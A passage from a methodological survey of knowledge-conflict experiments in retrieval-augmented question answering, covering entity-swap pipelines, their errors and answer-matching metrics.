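GPT-4o adopted the false answer 58.2% of the time when given only the altered document, and 38.3% of the time when four related documents were added. Claude Opus's rate fell less, from 28.7% to 23.7%. Some of the added documents may have supported the true answer. As when FiD's passages were only partly altered, a false answer has less influence when other evidence is present.

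One example supports the suspicion that edited passages can aid recall. GPT-4o was asked where Ivan Rybovalov was born, and the correct answer was Simferopol. Without a document, the model answered "Kharkiv". When the document gave "Sevastopol", the model repeated it, but when the document gave the comical "Simpsonsopolis", the model answered "Simferopol". It probably worked out the real name from the joke.

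### Do crude swaps exaggerate stubbornness?

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that models often reject an altered passage because it makes no sense. One of their passages calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", and the rest of the sentence might lead any reader to the same answer.

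Researchers asked eight language models questions from PopQA, a set of questions about entities in Wikidata, and kept those for which a model had a stable answer of its own. They then compared two kinds of false evidence: a text that the model had written from memory, with its answer replaced by a false one, and a new passage that ChatGPT wrote to support a false answer. The models had to choose between their original answer, the false one and "uncertain".

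When names in the passage were swapped, the models often kept their original answers, particularly the three commercial ones. They mostly switched to the passage's answer when the passage was newly written. When two such newly written passages were the only evidence, the memorization ratio ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% across the eight models, with ChatGPT at 3.7% and GPT-4 at 8.9%.

This is good evidence that crude edits made these models seem less likely to follow a passage than they were. Other results support this, including the models' resistance to type swaps and to the comical names in *ClashEval*. But besides being more coherent than the edited passages, ChatGPT's texts include invented support for the false answer. In one, Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, an official website lists it as such, and the royal palace is there. An edited Wikipedia passage may mention the false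 answer only once, so some of the effect probably comes from repetition and invented support.

Crude edits don't explain all of the earlier results either. Chen, Zhang and Choi used the same kind of swap as Longpre and colleagues, but FiD still followed the altered passages. Longpre and colleagues found ratios of 27.1% and 1.5% on two groups of questions edited the same way, and further training removed most of the difference. Claude Opus usually kept its correct answers in *ClashEval*, where many edits changed only a number and left the text readable. A strange passage seems to make a model more likely to fall back on memory, but the effect also depends on what the model remembers and how it was trained.

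Xie and colleagues also found that models kept their original answers much more often when the evidence was mixed. With one passage for each answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA rose to between 43.0% and 65.4%. GPT-4 still gave its original answer slightly more often than the alternative (50.3%) when two of the three passages contradicted it. Because every false passage was coherent here, this supports Chen, Zhang and Choi's proposal that memory acts as a tie-breaker.

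However, the order of the passages strongly affected some models. Llama 2's ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting its own answer came first and 82.8% when it came second. Always putting the false passage last would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion about Llama 2 from always putting it first.

### Do artificial conflicts resemble real retrieval?

In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) objected more broadly that artificial evidence, whether edited or newly written, differs too much from what search engines return. Their comparison included ConflictQA, a dataset that Xie and colleagues built from coherent passages.

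The dataset contains 1,329 claims from fact-checking websites, each with up to five pieces of web evidence that annotators labelled as supporting the claim, refuting it or being insufficient. Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B judged each claim as true, false or neither, with and without the evidence.

Their measure of evidence use starts from the change in each verdict's probability. If a verdict has probability $P$ without the evidence and $P'$ with it, the rescaled change is

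$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P' - P}{1 - P} & \text{if } P' \ge P \\[2ex] \dfrac{P' - P}{P} & \text{if } P' < P \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, is half of the largest possible rise, so $\Delta = 0.5$. The final score is the average of $\Delta$ over the three verdicts, with the sign reversed for the two that the evidence does not favour. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the evidence shifted the model's predictions in the wrong direction.

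On the artificial datasets, the models responded strongly to supporting evidence, but refuting evidence often produced negative scores. On the real evidence, negative scores were rare and the response to supporting evidence was weaker. Real evidence also conflicted with the models' memory less often. For Llama, 58.1% of the real supporting evidence contradicted the model's own verdict, compared with 97.4% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact and 71.2% of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA.

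A rate of 58.1% is not low, though. It covers only evidence that clearly supported a claim, and about half of the retrieved evidence took no clear side, so the overall rate was lower. Fact-checkers also choose contested claims, which may produce more conflicts than ordinary questions would. The figures show that artificial datasets contain an unusual number of conflicts, but they don't reliably indicate how many a typical question-answering system encounters.

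For answer-swap tests, the more serious problem is that models responded differently to the real evidence. The frequency of conflicts matters less, because experimenters create the conflict on purpose. Web evidence is longer and more hedged than a passage built to contain one clear answer, so a model that follows nearly every altered passage might make much less use of ordinary search results. Hagström and colleagues tested only claim verification and only two fairly small models, so it is uncertain how far this applies to question answering.

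### One false passage among other search results

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) introduced GRAB-RAG, a benchmark somewhat closer to real retrieval. It places one altered gold passage among four hard negatives. The questions come from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the models are versions of Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. All the models could decline to answer.

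Setiawan tested three prompts and two procedures that compared the model's answer or its passages with the answer it gave from memory. Across the five methods, the models gave 2,350 answers to questions with an altered passage.

| Answer | Share of the 2,350 answers |
|---|---|
| The planted entity | 59.6% |
| The true answer | 4.3% |
| Something else | 36.2% |

The models declined to answer in about 70% of all cases, so they gave the planted entity in only about 18%. When all five passages were hard negatives and the prompt included an instruction to decline if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of the questions in each test. With one altered passage and the same prompt, they answered 41.6% on average. The passages were otherwise of the same kind, so the altered one almost certainly led the models to answer.

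The low share of true answers is weaker evidence about how models resolve conflicts. Without passages, the three models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly, so they had no correct answer memorized for most of them. The prompts also included an instruction to use only the supplied context.

The share of answers that gave the planted entity also varied by dataset, from 66% to 69% on Natural Questions but only 45% to 50% on HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that changing one fact in a HotpotQA passage often breaks its connection to the other facts the question needs, which makes the error easier to notice. Xie and colleagues raised a similar objection, though here an inconsistency seems to make models decline to answer more often, not just return to their original answers.

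Larger and newer models also adopt false answers. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on multiple-choice questions that all five could answer reliably without a document. They then gave each model a document arguing for a wrong option. With results pooled across the models, the models chose the false option in most cases on ConflictQA and on psychology, economics and health questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of advanced subject knowledge. They did not choose it in most cases on FaithEval, where the false claims tend to be obvious.

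GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their original answers most often. The experiment used complete documents rather than swapped names, so it doesn't show how the same models would respond to the 2021 test. It does show that current models sometimes adopt false answers even when they know the true one.

### Following a false passage as success and as failure

These experiments score the same behaviour differently. The table shows how each would score three responses to the altered passage about the Nobel Prize, all given by a model that knows the true answer.

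| Response | Longpre and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Setiawan |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marie Curie" | Success, because the answer came from the passage | Error | Failure |
| "Wilhelm Röntgen" | Reliance on memory | Correct | Failure, because the model did not decline |
| No answer | "Other" | Neither answer | Success |

The scores differ because the experiments measure different things. An answer swap tests whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's memory, and the passage is false only so that the two sources give different answers. A truthfulness test measures whether the answer is right, so a model that repeats a false passage fails. GRAB-RAG tests whether a model notices that its evidence is unreliable, so it counts even the true answer as a failure.

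Whether it is good for a model to follow its passages depends on how reliable they are. Suppose that a passage is right with probability $r$ and the model's memory with probability $m$, independently of each other. The passage alone is right with probability $r(1-m)$, and memory alone with probability $(1-r)m$. Following the passage is the better general policy when

$$r(1-m) > (1-r)m$$

which simplifies to $r > m$. GPT-4o got 46.7% of the *ClashEval* questions right without a document, so on similar questions it should generally follow its documents if more than 46.7% of them are correct. That is a low bar for a decent document collection. But *ClashEval* includes up to ten altered versions of each document, so a model that always trusted its documents would do badly there and might still do well in practice. Wu and colleagues themselves caution that their error rates don't represent ordinary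 use.

A model can do better than always trusting the document or always trusting its own memory if it can tell which is more reliable for a particular question. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusted for the different ranges of the two scores, and kept the more confident answer. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, although the model also stuck to its own wrong answers more often.

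Setiawan's stricter method made models decline to answer when their answer from the passages conflicted with a confident answer from memory. The share of questions they answered fell from 41.6% to 13.3% when a passage was false. But it also fell from 79.3% to 33.4% when the passages were reliable, so the method gave up much of the benefit of retrieval.

A model can also report the conflict so that the user can check it. Luo and colleagues found that only about a third of the multiple-choice responses did this. Gemini and the two open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. In another experiment, which used realistic writing tasks, the models reported nearly all of the least plausible false claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

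## Errors in finding and replacing entities

In most of these experiments, a program makes the swaps. It detects a name, links it to an entry in a knowledge base, chooses a replacement, substitutes it wherever the old name appears and checks the result. If any of these steps goes wrong, the model's answer may change or stay the same for reasons unrelated to how the model uses evidence.

Liu and colleagues found one such mistake when they examined the 27 of 100 answers that changed in their joint entity swap. The question was "Who sings So Come and Dance with Me Jai Ho?" The song's title is "Jai Ho", but the entity linker marked everything from "So" onwards as the title. The program replaced that whole phrase in the question but apparently left "Jai Ho" in the passages, so the question and the passages no longer referred to the same song.

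This is in effect a question-only swap, so a model that reads its passages should stop giving its original answer. FiD changed its answer, but the experiment counted this as instability.

### Detecting and linking the name

The linker was ELQ, which Li, Min and colleagues introduced in *Efficient One-Pass End-to-End Entity Linking for Questions* (2020). They designed it for search queries, which are difficult to link because people often type them without capitals or punctuation. ELQ turns each token of the question into a vector, then treats every sequence of tokens up to a maximum length as a possible name. The probability that tokens $i$ to $j$ form a name is

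$$P_{ij} = \sigma\Big(a_i + b_j + \sum_{k=i}^{j} m_k\Big)$$

where $a_i$ reflects how much token $i$ looks like the start of a name, $b_j$ how much token $j$ looks like the end of one, and $m_k$ how much token $k$ looks like any part of one. The function $\sigma$ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. ELQ then averages the vectors of the tokens in the name and compares the result with a vector for each Wikipedia entry.

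The sum in this formula may explain the "Jai Ho" error. Adding a word with a positive score makes a span more probable, and "come and dance with me" looks like part of a song title.

On WebQSP, a question set partly used to train ELQ, 91.0% of the entities ELQ proposed were correct and it found 87.0% of the true ones, for an F1 score of 89.0. On GraphQuestions, which it had not trained on, 74.7% of its proposed entities were correct and it found 66.4% of the true ones, for an F1 score of 70.3. Li and colleagues did not measure ELQ's accuracy on Natural Questions, the dataset used in the joint swap.

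These scores also don't quite measure what a swap requires. Li and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if ELQ chose the right entity and its span overlapped the true one. The overlong "Jai Ho" span would therefore count as correct, as long as ELQ linked it to the right song. They also excluded questions without a Wikipedia entity, so the scores don't measure how often ELQ marks a name where there is none.

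ELQ also misses names. Failing to find every entity accounted for 51.8% of its errors on GraphQuestions. Liu and colleagues noticed that it missed the song title in the Natural Questions example "Who sings every light in the house is on?" It also missed "It's Gonna Take a Miracle" because the title appeared in the question as "It Going to Take a Miracle".

If the linker finds no name in a question, the question drops out of the test. Finding only one of two names is more harmful, because the question then passes the filter for single-entity questions. The other name stays in place and may help the model recall its original answer, and the test would count that recall as reading.

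The program can find a name and still link it to the wrong Wikidata entry. In one of Longpre and colleagues' examples of alias substitution, the question was what is east of the Jordan River, and the answer was the country Jordan. The edited passage described "The His Airness River". "His Airness" is a nickname of the basketball player Michael Jordan, so the linker had evidently matched the country to him. The model answered "al-qurnah", which counted as neither the original answer nor the substitute. Corpus substitution is less vulnerable to this error because it needs only the answer's type, not its Wikidata entry.

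### Choosing the replacement

Most programs replace an entity with another of the same type, but the types are broad. In another example from Longpre and colleagues, the program replaced "3.2 million" with "1000 sq metres" because both are numeric. According to the edited passage, the United States had "1000 sq metres farmers and 757,900 ag workers". When asked how many farmers there were, the model answered 757,900. The test counted this as a failure to use the passage, but the answer was reasonable given that the replacement had turned the passage into nonsense.

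A replacement can also be of the right type but impossible in its context. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, used an automatic pipeline to make 99,094 answer swaps. In a passage about the actor David Soul, it replaced Chicago with Amritsar, so that he came from "Amritsar, Illinois" and the Chicago White Sox baseball team became the Amritsar White Sox. If a model rejects this passage, the reason may be the impossible geography rather than what the model learned in training about where Soul came from.

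The choice of replacement names affects the score, even when all the names are plausible. When Yan and colleagues replaced people's names with common US names, BERT scored 54.6% on both SearchQA and TriviaQA. With romanised Chinese names, it scored 46.2% on SearchQA and 44.8% on TriviaQA. The questions and surrounding text were the same, so a test that uses only one pool of names doesn't fully measure how well a model handles renaming.

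Joint entity swaps can also fail when the new entity has the same true answer as the old one. Suppose the original question asks for the currency of France and the edited one asks for the currency of Germany. A model that ignores the passages will answer "the euro" both times, and the test will wrongly count the unchanged answer as a sign that it read them. The same problem can arise if the model knows nothing about the new entity, because it then has no remembered answer to give instead of the one in the passages.

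Liu and colleagues chose names that appeared in training questions, which reduces the risk that the model has no information about them. But neither of their two conditions for the swap required the new entity to be of the same kind as the old one, so some of the edited questions may have been odd.

### Replacing every mention

Passages rarely refer to a person or thing by the same name throughout. A biography might give a person's full name once, then use only the surname or a pronoun. If the program replaces only the full name, part of the original answer remains in the passage.

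Setiawan took unusual care over this in GRAB-RAG. The program tries several kinds of swap in order and uses the first that succeeds:

1. If the answer is a year, or contains one, it moves the year by 10, 20 or 30.
2. If the answer is a whole number of two to five digits, it changes the number by roughly 10% to 30%.
3. If the answer is a name, it finds another of the same type and, where possible, of similar length.
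4. If no single name covers the answer, it replaces a name inside it.

Before making a swap, the program rejects passages that would be hard to clean, such as those with a parenthesis that begins with "born" and repeats part of the answer. It also rejects passages that contain the possessive of any answer word of six or more letters, such as "Röntgen's". After the swap, it removes shorter forms of the original answer and corrects "a" or "an" before the new name.

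Some edited passages still contained clues to the original answer. In a passage about American football coaches, the program changed "Don Shula" to "Linda Warren", but the next sentence still began "Shula retired". In another, "the National Broadcasting Company (NBC)" became "the Pakistan Navy (NBC)". Neither passage contains the full original answer, so an automatic search missed both and found no leaks in any of the 532 edited passages. A model could work out the original answer from the remaining surname or abbreviation, and the test would wrongly count that answer as memory.

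Details in parentheses can also identify the original entity without repeating its name. When the program changed the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer, the passage kept Lynn's year and place of birth. Removing every such detail would mean rewriting the passage.

The pipeline in *Faithfulness-QA* can leave the original answer in the edited passage. It accepts a name that contains the answer or is part of it, and replaces only that name. Its filters do not check whether the original answer remains. In one example, the new answer is supposed to be Sri Lanka, but the edited passage still calls the rufiyaa "the currency of the Maldives". This may be an error in the paper's table of examples, but the pipeline could produce such a passage.

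Ju and colleagues did not change pronouns, so a woman's name could replace a man's in a passage that later called the person "he". Yan and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting first names into male, female and neutral. They also replaced first names and surnames separately, so a later mention of the surname alone should change as well.

### How much a variant name matters

The damage from a surviving alias depends partly on whether the model connects it with the original entity. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied this using Wikipedia redirects, which send readers from an alternative title to the main article, such as from "NYT" to "The New York Times". Each of the 14,672 facts in their dataset, RedirectQA, has a question with the entity's usual name and at least one otherwise identical question with a variant,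 so the correct answer stays the same. Thirteen language models answered the questions without passages.

The models were most consistent when names differed only in spelling, punctuation or accents, less consistent with common errors, and least consistent with alternative names and abbreviations. The openly available model Pythia-12B gave Cape Town as the birthplace of both "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee". It correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but gave actor for his pseudonym, Jack Back. Sometimes the variant name produced the better answer. The model gave baseball as José García Castro's sport, but correctly gave soccer for "Pepillo II", another name for the same man.

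In a preliminary test, Pythia-12B answered 14,489 pairs of PopQA questions, each pair naming the same entity by its usual name and by a variant. It got one version right and the other wrong in 23.7% of pairs, but the total includes many pairs where the model didn't know the fact. Of the roughly 7,100 pairs it answered correctly under the usual name, it failed on about 40% under the variant. Larger models tended to be more consistent, but even the strongest were not fully consistent.

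These results suggest that a surviving spelling variant helps a model's recall almost as much as the original name does, while a nickname or initialism may help much less. But the models were tested without passages, so the results don't show that such leaks are harmless. A model given a passage can copy "NBC" from it without recalling anything about NBC.

Aliases also complicate tests of what a model has memorized. A model that fails a closed-book question under one name for an entity may still answer correctly under the name used in the passage. An experimenter can then mistake a low memorization ratio for a lack of knowledge when the model followed the passages over its memorized answer. In a joint entity swap, an obscure name for a famous replacement can stop the model from recalling the competing answer.

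### What the audits found

Longpre and colleagues graded 80 to 100 Natural Questions examples for each type of substitution. They judged fluency by whether the new answer fitted the passage grammatically. To judge correctness, they read the question and the edited passage, marked the words that answered the question and compared them with the substitute.

| Passage | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|
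| Original | 98% | 91% |
| Popularity substitution | 98% | 87% |
| Corpus substitution | 84% | 82% |
| Alias substitution | 86% | 80% |
| Type-swap substitution | 16% | Not measured |

Readers chose the expected answer in 91% of the original passages and 82% of those edited by corpus substitution, so editing does not account for all of the 18% failure rate. Dividing 82 by 91 suggests that a careful reader who could answer from the original passages would miss the substitute in about 10% of the edited ones. T5 rarely gave the substitute on more than half of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so faulty passages probably explain only a modest part of its failures.

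Popularity substitution may have done better because it draws names from Wikidata, whereas corpus substitution uses any answer string in the dataset, including "1000 sq metres". Type swaps were deliberately low in fluency.

Yan and colleagues checked 30 TriviaQA examples for each of three types of entity. Their program misidentified the part of the name to replace in two to four examples of each type, and made one to four errors in the substitution itself. These samples are too small to show which type is most error-prone.

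Setiawan reported a larger audit of 200 GRAB-RAG swaps, split evenly between Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Of these, 59% read naturally and 28% were borderline because they were slightly awkward or contained a clue such as "Shula". The remaining 13% were broken, with a 95% interval of 9% to 17%. One broken passage described a conflict between Indonesia and Samuel Adams Brewery because the swap had replaced the Dutch Empire with the brewery. In others, a shifted date put a conviction before the alleged crime.

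Organisations were the worst category, with 41% of swaps broken, compared with 9% to 10% for people and locations. The label "organisation" covers companies, sports teams and political bodies, which can rarely replace one another.

One person assigned all the labels, and the interval doesn't account for errors of judgement. The passage in which the Pakistan Navy broadcasts a programme counted as borderline, and a stricter reader would probably call it broken. Still, broken swaps don't seem to explain the main result. When Setiawan kept only the fluent and borderline passages from the audit, the share of questions that the models answered rose from 33.0% to 34.1%.

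An audit can also overstate the quality of the data if it tests only what a program can easily measure. All 200 sampled *Faithfulness-QA* examples passed checks that the new name was present, the old one was gone, the passage had changed and its length was reasonable. A passage containing "Amritsar, Illinois" would pass all four. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't assess whether a passage is natural or grammatical. The sample also came entirely from SQuAD, so it included nothing from TriviaQA, the source of the Amritsar and Maldives examples.

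### Which questions can be swapped

Stricter rules produce cleaner passages but exclude more questions. The table gives the share of questions that each program could edit.

| Dataset | Setiawan | Yan and colleagues | Ju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.4% | 40.1% | – |
| HotpotQA | 66.0% | 44.3% | – |
| SQuAD | – | 24.9% | 56.0% |
| TriviaQA | – | 55.9% | 57.4% |

The large difference on SQuAD is at least partly because Yan and colleagues replaced only people, organisations and places, while Ju and colleagues also replaced dates and numbers. In *Faithfulness-QA*, 64.0% of the rejected questions had no answer that the program could match to a name. Many such answers are descriptions or common nouns, so researchers can learn little from entity swaps about how models answer questions that ask for explanations or definitions.

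The questions that remain are also easier. With the correct passages, the models in GRAB-RAG scored 22.6 points higher on the Natural Questions items that the program could swap than on those it couldn't, and 10.7 points higher on HotpotQA. Given the share of questions in each group, scores on the swappable questions were about 13 points higher than on the full Natural Questions sample and about 4 points higher than on the full HotpotQA sample.

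This could bias the findings in either direction. Setiawan argues that it makes them conservative, because the models accepted false passages even on easy questions. But a question is easy here if the model readily finds its answer in the passage, and the same ability could make the model more likely to pick up a planted answer. On questions with less clear-cut answers, it might decline to answer more often.

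### Which way each error biases the result

An unchanged answer has opposite meanings in the two swaps, so errors that keep answers the same have opposite effects on their results. The table gives the most likely direction of each error's effect.

| Error | Joint entity swap | Answer swap |
|---|---|---|
| The marked name is too long | Understates reading, because the question changes but the passages do not | Overstates memory, because shorter forms of the original answer stay in the passage |
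| The linker misses one of two names in the question | Overstates reading, because the remaining name can help the model recall its original answer | Little effect, because the question does not change |
| Another name for the old entity stays in the passage | Understates reading, because the answer may still belong to the old entity | Overstates memory, because the model can copy or infer the original answer |
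| The replacement has the wrong type or makes no sense | Understates reading, because the model may doubt a passage it would otherwise use | Overstates memory, or produces more answers that match neither entity |
| The old and new entities have the same true answer | Overstates reading, because recall also leaves the answer unchanged | Does not arise |
| The model knows little about the new entity | Overstates reading, because memory offers no competing answer | Can overstate memory, because models sometimes adopt obscure names less readily |
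| The test includes only questions that are easy to swap | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Broken grammar usually has the same effect as an implausible replacement, though a wrong "a" or "an" probably matters much less than a replacement that puts a brewery at war with Indonesia.

Several of these errors can occur in one dataset and partly cancel each other out, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the swaps were free of errors.

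### Checks for each error

A text search can catch the simplest mistakes. After a joint entity swap, the new name should appear in both the question and the passages, and the old name in neither. The "Jai Ho" question would have failed this check, because the new title was not in the passages. Finding surviving aliases requires a list of the entity's other names. Wikipedia's redirects are a good source, since they include birth names, surnames, initialisms and common misspellings. The search should also include the reference answer, in case the program matched it to a longer or shorter name.

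No search of this kind will detect an absurd replacement or a revealing date of birth. To find these, people need to read a sample of edited passages and try to answer the questions from them, as Longpre and colleagues did, with some original passages mixed in as a baseline. More specific types, such as "US state" instead of "location", would prevent many of the worst replacements. Ju and colleagues also suggest filtering out inconsistent passages with a model that detects contradictions.

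For joint entity swaps, the experimenter should ask the model about both the old and the new entity without passages, preferably using more than one name for each. If the model gives the same answer for both, the question can't distinguish reading from recall. If it has no answer for the new entity, the question doesn't test whether the model would answer from memory instead of the passages.

For answer swaps, alias substitution gives an estimate of how many changes come from the editing itself.

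Liu and colleagues found the "Jai Ho" error by inspecting the 27 answers that had changed. But errors that overstate how much the model reads would be among the 73 unchanged answers, so a fair check needs a sample from both groups.

To measure selection, the experimenter can compare the model's accuracy on the original versions of the swapped and excluded questions, as Setiawan did. A random-passage test on both groups can also show whether the model's answers depend on the passages to a similar degree, which accuracy alone can't. The test works on the excluded questions because it doesn't require names.

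## When a changed answer is not a different answer

Even if every swap is flawless, an experiment still needs a way to decide whether the answers before and after it are the same. In the joint entity swap by Liu and colleagues, "624 CE" and "13 March 624 CE" counted as different answers, although they differ only in precision (a granularity mismatch). Most experiments use simple string comparison, which can mistake such a pair for an effect of the swap and can also miss a real change.

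### How exact match and token F1 work

Exact match and token F1 both usually start by lowercasing the answer and the reference and removing articles, punctuation and extra spaces. Exact match then gives 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 if they aren't. Token F1 splits them at the spaces and gives partial credit for the words they share. If a question has several reference answers, both measures keep the highest score.

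Let $m$ be the number of shared words, $n_a$ the number of words in the answer and $n_r$ the number in the reference. Precision is $P = m/n_a$, recall is $R = m/n_r$, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{n_a+n_r}$$

An experimenter can compare two answers from the same model by treating the first as the reference. Suppose the first answer is "624 CE" and the second is "13 March 624 CE". The first has two words, the second has four, and they share two, so exact match is 0 and F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. If two answers agree only when F1 is at least 0.8, this pair still counts as a change.

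Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an answer swap moves the year by a decade, and the model's answer changes from "13 March 624 CE" to "13 March 634 CE". These share three of their four words, so F1 is 0.75. The contradictory dates score higher than the compatible ones, so any threshold low enough to count the compatible pair as a match would count the contradictory pair too.

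Whether an answer counts as changed also depends too much on its length. If the shorter answer lies entirely inside the longer one and has a fraction $r$ of its words, F1 is $2r/(1+r)$, which reaches 0.8 only when $r$ is at least two thirds. Adding one word therefore makes a one-word answer count as different, but not a two-word answer.

### When a difference in precision is a real change

The same difficulty arises with places, names and quantities. Several examples in the table come from *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022), and the Tim Cook example comes from *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021). The "Paris" and "3,200,000" rows are illustrations.

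| First answer | Second answer | F1 | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris, France | 0.67 | Yes |
| Paris | France | 0 | Yes, but "France" is no answer if the question asks for a city |
| Timothy Donald Cook | Tim Cook | 0.40 | Yes |
| secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | Yes, if the question asks which teachers |
| infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | No |
| 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | Yes |
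| 3.2 million | 3,200,000 | 0 | Yes |
| 3.2 million | 2.2 million | 0.50 | No |

The last row shows FiD's mistake about American farmers, which gets half credit, while the correct number written out in full gets none. Exact match deletes punctuation, which turns "3.2 million" into "32 million", so an answer ten times too large would count as correct.

Bulian and colleagues propose a better criterion, under which one answer can replace another if, given the question and the passage, it keeps all the relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. Unlike exact match and F1, this criterion is asymmetric. "13 March 624 CE" can normally replace "624 CE", but not the reverse if the question asks for the day.

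By this standard, a difference in precision is a real change when the person asking loses something they asked for. In a test of evidence use, the source of the extra detail can also make the change real. Bulian and colleagues warn that generative models may add a more precise date or a middle name that the passage does not support. If none of FiD's passages gave a day in March, the day in the longer answer would have come from memory or a guess, even though the two answers agree. If a passage did give the full date, FiD probably copied a longer phrase. Liu and colleagues don't report which answer came first or what the passages contained.

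### What the "other" answers were

For each type of substitution, Longpre and colleagues sampled 40 of the "other" answers, which matched neither the original nor the substitute, and sorted them by hand. Each answer therefore counts for 2.5% in the table. The last column shows results for the reader model that selects a span of the passage.

| What the "other" answer was | Alias substitution | Corpus substitution | Type swap | Corpus substitution, span-selecting reader |
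|---|---|---|---|---|
| A form of the original answer | 40% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| A form of the substitute | – | 12.5% | 7.5% | 25% |
| Another correct answer | 2.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% | – |
| An unrelated phrase from the passage | 27.5% | 17.5% | 22.5% | 65% |
| An invented answer | 15% | 47.5% | 65% | – |
| Something else | 15% | 2.5% | 0% | – |

Scoring errors are most common after alias substitution. The 40% figure comes from only 40 answers, so its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 55%. At least 15% of all answers after alias substitution were "other", which suggests that at least 9% would still be "other" after correcting those that were forms of the original answer. A harmless change of name therefore seems to change the model's answer, but less often than the raw count implies.

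After corpus substitution, about a fifth of the "other" answers were variants of the original or substitute answer. For example, the model answered "the astros" instead of "the Houston Astros", and it answered "Amsterdam" when the passage named New Amsterdam as the winner at the Bay of Pigs. Both pairs have an F1 of 0.67, the same as the two dates. The second pair is harder to judge because Amsterdam and New Amsterdam are different places, but the model evidently took its answer from the altered passage.

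The "other correct answers" can also come from the passage. In one example, an edited passage said that a woman called Abby had graduated from Canberra and earned a master's degree from Georgia State. When asked where Abby went to college, the model answered Georgia State. This answer came from the passage but received no credit.

The effect on the memorization ratio may be small. The earlier invented example had 120 original answers, 280 substitutes and 200 others. If the proportions found after corpus substitution applied, 15 of the 200 others would count as original answers and 25 as substitutes. The ratio would rise only from 30% to 30.7%. But the share of all 600 questions on which the model followed the passage would rise from 46.7% to 50.8%, or to 55% if the other correct answers also came from the passage.

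### Alias lists and trained matchers

The most direct remedy is to accept more names for each answer. Si and colleagues looked up each reference answer in a knowledge base and added its aliases, which raised the average number of accepted answers per question in Natural Questions from 1.7 to 13. Exact-match scores for the same predictions rose from 49.9% to 54.7% on TriviaQA, from 34.9% to 36.4% on Natural Questions and from 18.9% to 19.6% on SQuAD. TriviaQA gained most because 93% of its answers are entities.

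Accepting more answers can only raise a score, so the researchers also checked whether the newly accepted answers were correct. For each dataset, they read 50 predictions whose scoring had changed from wrong to right, and judged 47 to 50 of them correct. One debatable case was "Rufus" as the singer of "Tell Me Something Good", where the reference answer was "Rufus and Chaka Khan".

Alias lists help less when answers differ in precision. A list of alternative names won't link a year to a day within that year, and a list that mixes levels of precision creates new errors. The knowledge base gave "France" as an alias of "Paris", so a model could have got credit for answering "France" when asked which French city a torch relay started in. Another alias, "Everton F.C.", is a correct name for Everton Football Club but was wrong here because the question asked for the club's nickname. For dates and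 places, an experimenter would do better to list the acceptable answers at each level of precision and decide in advance which levels answer the question.

Bulian and colleagues tried to learn the comparison from human judgements instead. They collected over 23,000 ratings of SQuAD answers that did not exactly match a reference, and the raters considered 55% of the pairs equivalent. As a result, exact match exaggerated the differences between systems. By exact match, the older model BiDAF scored 71.6% and the stronger model Luke scored 89.8%, a gap of 18.1 points. By human judgement, they scored 83.3% and 96.8%, a gap of 13.5 points. Comparing the same model before and after an edit could go wrong in a similar way if the edit makes the model word its answers less conventionally.

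They then trained a BERT model on these ratings to predict whether two answers are equivalent, given the question. It matched the human label for 89.7% of test pairs, compared with 82.9% for F1 with its best threshold. A later project, *CFMatch* (2024), added synthetic examples to the same ratings and used Wikipedia to expand the lists of aliases. But the BERT model's weakness with over-precise answers matters for the two dates. In a small experiment, it generally accepted such answers from generative models, including details that the passages might not support.

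Some of these errors still occur in newer experiments with altered passages. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited one statement in a passage to support a wrong answer and measured how often fifteen systems adopted it. They checked their matching program by hand on 450 outputs, including 150 that the program had classed as giving neither the true answer nor the planted one. Nine of these actually gave the true answer and six gave the planted one. The program made 26 errors across the 450 outputs, 12 of which involved aliases or formatting. The sample contained equal numbers from each category, so this low error rate doesn't show how common errors were in the full results.

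### Language models as graders

Many researchers now use a language model to grade answers because it can easily recognise that Tim Cook and Timothy Donald Cook are the same man. But in an answer swap, the grader has to accept a false answer that contradicts what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether thirteen language models could do this.

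The researchers took questions from four datasets and replaced each reference answer with a wrong one. For a random swap, they used another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a wrong answer that fitted the question. They kept a replacement only if it conflicted with what the graders believed. Each question had two full-sentence candidate answers, one agreeing with the original reference and one with the replacement.

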